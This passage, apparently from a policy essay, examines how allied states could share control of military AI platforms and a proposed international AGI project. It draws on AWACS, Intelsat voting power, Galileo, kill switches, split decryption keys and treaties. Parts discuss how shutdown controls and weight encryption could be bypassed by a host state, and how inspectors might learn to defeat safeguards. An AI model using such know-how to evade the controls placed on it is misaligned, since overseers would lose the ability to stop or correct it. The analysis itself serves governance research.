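| Law-following agents | Little effect, since the two sides mostly disagreed about lawful uses | They refuse, unless they accept the secret opinion |
| Developer safeguards and the accord | Little effect | Little effect, because the model openly obeys the government |

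The measures in the first two rows would have made the real dispute much less damaging, but they would also make the imagined abuse easier, because the formula for withdrawal leverage is the same whether the supplier demands money or restraint. Suppose a supplier will certainly leave if the search goes ahead. In the earlier example, losing the supplier costs a government $220 million if it has no alternative and $30 million if it has a standby. If officials would pay up to $100 million to carry out the search, they would give it up if they had no alternative but proceed if they had a standby.

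In March 2026, the US General Services Administration's first draft of a contract clause on language models gave the government an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI "for any lawful Government purpose", according to the law firm Baker Botts. The clause would have overridden conflicting commercial terms, including suppliers' safety policies. Suppliers would have lost one source of leverage over agencies, the power to restrict use, and Anthropic had just refused to give up limits of this kind. After industry objected, the June draft dropped the broad licence and restricted use to the work described in each contract.

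A state can reasonably free itself from dependence on its suppliers if it gives their role as a check on government to people with a better claim to it, such as judges, inspectors and legislators. Preserving lock-in so that companies can restrain the government would be a poor alternative, because it also lets suppliers raise their prices, and their executives might restrain the wrong government or never object at all.

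The Pentagon can already add suppliers and change models under its existing powers, while the limits on surveillance and the protections for staff must wait for legislation. However, Congress can influence the Pentagon through funding, which the government-owned data centres need. The Pentagon wanted to fund them through a special $350 billion defence package, but the House has approved a budget plan that allows only $60 billion, and the Senate has not agreed to any. If the Pentagon asks again next year, the new majority could approve the money on condition that inspectors outside the Pentagon receive a copy of the platform's records.

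## Shared control among allied states

An inspector with a copy of the Pentagon's records could warn Congress about misuse, but would have no duty to Norway or Poland. Allies that share a platform need some control of their own over both the strongest member's government and the companies that must obey it.

Allied states can share a system in four ways. They share use when each state's staff can log in, ownership when they decide together whether to sell, replace or rebuild the system, and operation when their own people run it. They share control over shutdown and access when no member can shut the system down or cut another member off unless others agree. An alliance can have one of these without the others. For example, officers from many NATO countries use Maven, but only Palantir can rewrite it.

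| System | Who uses it | Who owns it | Who runs it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's radar aircraft | NATO commands | NATO | Crews from 19 countries | NATO's command, while each country can withdraw only its own people |
| Intelsat in the 1960s | Its members | The members, in proportion to what they paid | An American company | The members' committee on paper, the company in practice |
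| Galileo | Anyone with a receiver | The European Union | EU agencies and contractors | The European Union |
| NATO's Maven | NATO headquarters | Palantir owns the software, NATO the data and servers | NATO staff, with Palantir's help | NATO at once, Palantir or Washington more slowly |

### Aircraft that belong to an alliance

Member states own nearly all the military equipment NATO uses. One of the few exceptions is a fleet of 14 radar aircraft, known as AWACS, which NATO owns itself. Their crews detect planes and ships hundreds of kilometres away and pass a shared picture of the battlefield to forces on land, at sea and in the air, which is roughly what Maven does for a headquarters. The aircraft, like Maven, came from an American company, in their case Boeing.

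Thirteen states paid $4.1 billion for NATO's original airborne early warning programme, according to *NATO Airborne Early Warning and Control Programme* (2021), a booklet from NAPMO, which manages it. NATO's *AWACS* puts the total since then at about $13 billion and lists 16 full participants, including the United States. Luxembourg licensed the aircraft and contributed money but no crew, according to an older NATO poster. Each participant has one seat on the programme's board, and command of the force alternates between a German and an American general. But the alliance's military command decides where the planes fly, and an American has always held its top post in Europe.

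In 2011 Germany twice kept its soldiers out of missions flown by NATO's shared AWACS force. Germans made up a third of the force's staff, according to OSW, a Warsaw research institute, but from January the planes were due to fly over Afghanistan without them because the government had not asked parliament to send them. In March Germany pulled 60 to 70 soldiers out of AWACS missions over the Mediterranean as NATO began to enforce an arms embargo on Libya (SAnews, *Germany withdraws from NATO operations*, 2011). The government then asked parliament to send crews to Afghanistan after all, to relieve allies who were busy with Libya. Foreign minister Guido Westerwelle recalled that NATO's experts had thought the Afghan mission could manage without Germans (*Speech by Foreign Minister Guido Westerwelle to the German Bundestag*, 2011).

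Germany could therefore keep its own people out of a mission it disliked, but withdrawing them did not ground the fleet. To ground it, Germany would have had to block the mission in NATO's council, which decides by consensus. Withdrawing staff in protest would probably have even less effect on operations that use an AI platform. An AWACS aircraft carries about 15 people, and replacing a third of them requires trained substitutes. If a small staff can run a targeting cell with Maven, a country that withdraws two officers hardly slows the cell's work.

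Members can also leave. Canada, then the third-largest contributor, withdrew its last personnel in 2014 to save money, and the force lost four complete flight crews, according to the Atlantic Council. The force kept operating, but under more financial pressure.

The strongest member can do more damage by changing its plans. In November 2023 NATO chose Boeing's E-7 as its replacement AWACS aircraft, without a competition. Defense News' *NATO eyes Swedish-Canadian jet for AWACS role in shift away from Boeing* (2026) recounts what followed. The US Air Force dropped the E-7 from its own spending plan in June 2025, and by November the Netherlands and the other European partners had abandoned their joint purchase of six. In July 2026, 11 allies, including Canada but not the United States, announced that they would buy up to ten Swedish GlobalEye aircraft instead.

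The allies recovered within eight months because a rival product existed and the old fleet can fly until 2035. Maven's users have fewer alternatives. Admiral Pierre Vandier, who heads NATO's transformation command, told Politico he knew of no current competitor to Palantir, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3.

### Intelsat and the power of a vote

Intelsat, the international organisation that owned the first global network of communications satellites, is a better guide to sharing control by voting. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains why the United States set it up with other countries when it had the technology to act alone. The US government wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and expected that the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving only rich countries.

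In 1964 the United States signed an interim agreement on communications satellites with European states, Canada, Japan and Australia. The agreement, published in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member votes in proportion to its share of the costs. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1 percent and its guaranteed minimum at 50.5 percent. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because newcomers could take at most 17 percent of the votes, and reducing 60.1 by 17 percent leaves 49.9. The starting share was probably nearer 61 percent.

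A share of the votes can be a poor guide to influence. The Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf popularised in the 1960s, measures influence by how often a member can decide the result. To calculate it:

1. List every group of members with enough votes to win. The number they need is the quota.
2. In each winning group, find the critical members, whose departure would make the group lose.
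3. Count how many times each member is critical, and divide by the total for all members.

Suppose A has 50 votes, B has 30 and C has 20.

| Group | Votes | Critical members if the quota is 51 | Critical members if the quota is 71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 | A and B | A and B |
| A and C | 70 | A and C | None, because the group loses |
| B and C | 50 | None, because the group loses | None, because the group loses |
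| A, B and C | 100 | A | A and B |
| Share of power | | A 60%, B 20%, C 20% | A 50%, B 50%, C 0% |

With a quota of 51, A is critical three times out of five, and B and C once each. B has ten more votes than C but no more power. With a quota of 71, A and B are each critical twice, and C is never critical. C still has a fifth of the votes, but it has no influence because it can't turn a losing group into a winning one or block the other two.

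A higher quota can therefore harm a small member, although people usually propose one to protect small members. Raising the quota again, to 81, would make all three members necessary, giving each a third of the power and the ability to block any decision.

Intelsat's rules produced the same two divisions of power, assuming the European states voted as a bloc, as they had negotiated. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed at least 12.5 percent of the votes in addition to the American share. Canada, Japan and Australia together had 8.5 percent, so only Europe could supply the extra votes. The United States and Europe therefore each had half the power, and the other three had none. On some of these matters, including launches and contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent if the committee had not agreed within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia could then give the Americans a majority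 without Europe, so the United States had 60 percent of the power, Europe had 20 percent, and the other three together had 20 percent.

The committee made most of its decisions unanimously. The index treats every grouping of members as equally likely, which is unrealistic given allies' habits. It measures what members could do if a dispute came to a vote, which can influence what they agree to beforehand.

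The United States accepted that its majority would be temporary. It wanted control over the early choices, especially the type of satellite, and promised to renegotiate later in return for a quick agreement. New terms took effect in 1973 and capped the American share of the votes at 40 percent.

### Proposals for an Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts this model to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The project would develop a new system, unlike a military platform that staff already use, but its members would face the same problem of sharing control with a dominant partner.

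The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, and the United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so it alone would decide them (a Banzhaf power of 100 percent). Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and what limits to set on its values, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Those limits should prevent the model from being loyal to one country or person.

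The two-thirds rule may protect allies less than it seems to. The plan reserves 23 percent of the equity for later investors, including companies, which would get no votes. If companies bought all 23 percent and the project counted only the remaining shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, enough to pass the two-thirds test alone. The main proposal would still require six founders to agree, but the draft treaty in the appendix omits that condition.

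Forethought calls the plan work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, so negotiators could presumably close this gap. The allies would have more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964, because US AI companies depend on chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands, whereas the United States needed no foreign technology to build satellites. This bargaining power might win the allies better terms, but it might also make them hold out longer.

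### Votes against a host

A fair voting rule gives members little control if one of them controls the equipment. Intelsat's manager was Comsat, which COMSAT (1978) describes as a privately owned corporation with a mandate from Congress. The US president appointed three of Comsat's 15 directors. The American government also had a monopoly on rockets. The European members could help vote down a launch, but they had no rocket for one that Washington opposed.

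Suppose three allies have 40, 30 and 30 votes, and a decision needs 51. Any two of them can pass it, so each has a third of the voting power. If the servers are on the first ally's territory, the result depends on what the members want to do.

| What it takes to carry out the decision | Host's power | Second ally's power | Third ally's power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough votes | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Enough votes and the host's cooperation, as for an upgrade | 60% | 20% | 20% |
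| Only the host, as for a shutdown | 100% | 0% | 0% |

A software licence has a similar effect, though usually more slowly. If the supplier's home government forbids updates, the other allies cannot get them even by a unanimous vote. The US government did not consult a council of allies before it cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June 2026, and a council could not have restored their access.

Europe dealt with its dependence on American satellite navigation by building a second system, Galileo, which the European Union owns and can keep running without American consent. In 2004 the EU and the United States agreed on a common design for an open civilian signal, and most new phones now use both systems. Someone who loses GPS may hardly notice, which brings the switching time in the withdrawal-leverage formula close to zero.

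Satellite navigation is an unusually easy case, though. The signals travel one way, so the operator learns nothing about who is using them. Every receiver also needs the same position and time data from either system. A second Maven would need its own copy of the intelligence feeds and permission rules, and officers who had practised on it.

### Copies, interfaces, treaties and keys

The simplest way to reduce a host's control is to run a copy of the platform on each member's soil. A member with its own copy can keep working if the host objects, and its searches stay within its borders. But 32 copies cost far more than one, and each needs engineers. More sites also make a breach of secrecy more likely. If every site had a 1 percent chance of a serious breach each year, independently of the rest, the annual chance of at least one breach among 32 sites would be about 27 percent. Copies can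 also slow down joint work, because members who install updates at different times may see different targets on what should be the same map.

A member state with its own copy of the software is protected from a shutdown, but the other members can still stop sending it intelligence. Separate copies also end any joint control over misuse, because once every government can run the software alone, the alliance can't stop one of them from using it against its own citizens.

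Common interfaces let several companies' products work together, so members can replace one product without rebuilding the rest. Vandier says NATO is trying to build such open digital systems. He thinks Europeans should aim for now to control their data and decide whom to share it with, and leave technological independence for later. According to Antena 3, German intelligence chose the French company ChapsVision over Palantir in May 2026, so there may soon be more vendors to connect.

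The successor to AWACS follows a similar approach. In February 2026 NATO began building a network that will connect aircraft, drones, satellites and ground sensors, some owned by the alliance and others by its members. A member could disconnect its own radar without switching off anyone else's. The drawback is that thirty-two states must first agree on formats, and more companies' engineers need access to secrets. After that, the alliance could replace a supplier much faster than it can today, but it would still depend on whoever maintains the connecting software.

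Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate access guarantees. A treaty guaranteeing access has an advantage over a contract with a supplier because it can also bind the supplier's home government. The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) is a useful precedent. It promised service to all areas of the world without discrimination and required the same charge for the same type of use. However, it was mainly for public telecommunications and excluded military purposes from the specialised services it allowed.

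A treaty for a military platform would need to promise more, perhaps that the home government will not order a cut-off without a year's notice and will license updates throughout that year. Such a treaty would cost little money and reveal few secrets, but it would be slow to negotiate, since even Intelsat's interim agreement took two years after Congress authorised the project. Enforcement would also be slow, and a country that lost its map in the middle of a war could not wait for arbitrators. The home government would probably insist on an exception for national security, which is the reason it would be most likely to give for a cut-off. A treaty mainly makes a promise politically harder to break, so it would make a threat to withdraw less believable but not impossible.

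The fourth remedy is joint authorisation, in which several members must approve a shutdown. Forethought's plan instead puts kill switches in the project's data centres and gives the leaders of all nine founders access to them, to stop the United States from seizing the data centres after it has AGI. But if any founder could use the switch alone, all of them would depend on the least reliable one. If each had a 2 percent chance per year of shutting the system down wrongly, through a mistake, a hack or a quarrel, the chance of a wrongful shutdown would be about 17 percent a year. Requiring two founders to act would lower it to about 1.3 percent if they acted independently, but a real crisis would probably push several of them towards the switch at once.

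Requiring more allies to approve a shutdown makes a wrongful one less likely but delays a justified one. If hackers take over a targeting platform, its operators may have only minutes to stop it, which is too little time to consult several governments. An alliance could let any member pause the platform for an hour and require the others' consent for a longer pause, although people can die if forces lose the platform's map for an hour during an offensive.

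Joint keys also can't force anyone to cooperate, so a host can still cut the electricity and a company can still stop writing updates. Forethought would therefore encrypt the model's weights, if that is technically feasible, and give each founder a part, so that at least six of the nine would have to agree to decrypt them. But a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it. The country hosting that computer could wait for the others to unlock the model and then take it, unless the hardware can prevent the host from accessing the decrypted copy.

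### The coalition seen from outside

Even if members solved all these problems, they could still have a great deal of power over everyone else. A coalition that pools money, chips and intelligence may be able to coerce outsiders more effectively than its strongest member could alone. The nine founding countries in Forethought's plan have less than a tenth of the world's population. Forethought accepts that this is unrepresentative and unjust, but thinks a small group may be the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions.

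Intelsat began in a similar way. The United States built the satellite system partly to influence developing countries. But within a month of the 1962 law that created Comsat, American officials had decided to keep those countries and the United Nations out of the negotiations, partly because they expected developing countries to want one vote each. Many developing countries joined later, but the interim agreement limited all newcomers to a combined 17 percent of the votes.

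Countries outside the AI project that agreed not to train frontier models could use restricted versions of the project's models and trade in AI products. Members would also promise not to use AI against these countries' sovereignty. The plan reserves 10 percent of the equity for countries in good standing, half of it in equal shares. With about 190 countries, each equal share would be about 0.03 percent of all the equity. A country that refused the terms would lose access to AI-related trade, an example of the chokepoint effect in which a coalition controls the hub.

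The argument for a coalition of allied states is that its members would fear one another enough to insist on checks, which a single government might not do. *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) includes the possibility that whoever reaches AGI first gains little because competitors soon catch up. In that case a coalition's hold over outsiders would also be brief, but outsiders can hardly count on that when deciding whether to accept its terms.

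### Reassuring rivals

A rival may fear the coalition enough to attack before the coalition's AI is ready. Patell and Guest (2026) examine this danger for the United States in *Demonstrating Restraint*. Their worst case is a decisive strategic advantage, which is one state's ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. They doubt AI will make this possible, but a government that believes its survival is at risk might go to war anyway.

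They describe two kinds of reassurance. Costly signals are actions that would put an aggressive state at a disadvantage, such as making a public promise that would damage its reputation if broken. Foreclosure guarantees would make an attack on a rival's survival very difficult or impossible. They also propose writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specification that developers train a model to follow.

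Promises of restraint face two difficulties. The first is the power shift problem. A penalty that would deter a government today may look trivial once it has overwhelming power, so an aggressive government could promise restraint and wait until then. The second is the type shift problem, in which a government's aims change. A sincere president may have an aggressive successor, and great power may change the president's own aims.

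Partial reassurance can be enough, however, because rivals are uncertain too. Suppose Beijing sees a 40 percent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50 percent chance that the United States would gain it if it is, and a 50 percent chance that Washington would then use it to threaten China's survival. The combined risk is 10 percent. A promise that halved the last figure would cut the risk to 5 percent, which might make war look like the worse choice.

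A coalition's promise of restraint could be more believable than a single state's, because one election would not change all its governments. This works only if the other members can stop the strongest one. If a multinational council relied on American servers and software, a rival would have good reason to ignore the council's votes.

The rival would also have trouble checking any promise about what the AI will do. It can count missile silos from space, but it can't tell from outside whether a NATO server holds the restrained model or an unrestricted copy. Inspectors with access to the weights could run tests, but they might learn how to defeat the system or steal it, and the coalition could retrain the model after they left. A limit on training new frontier models would be easier to verify because training them requires such large data centres. But checking that limit would not show how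 members use the models they already have, which need far less equipment to run.
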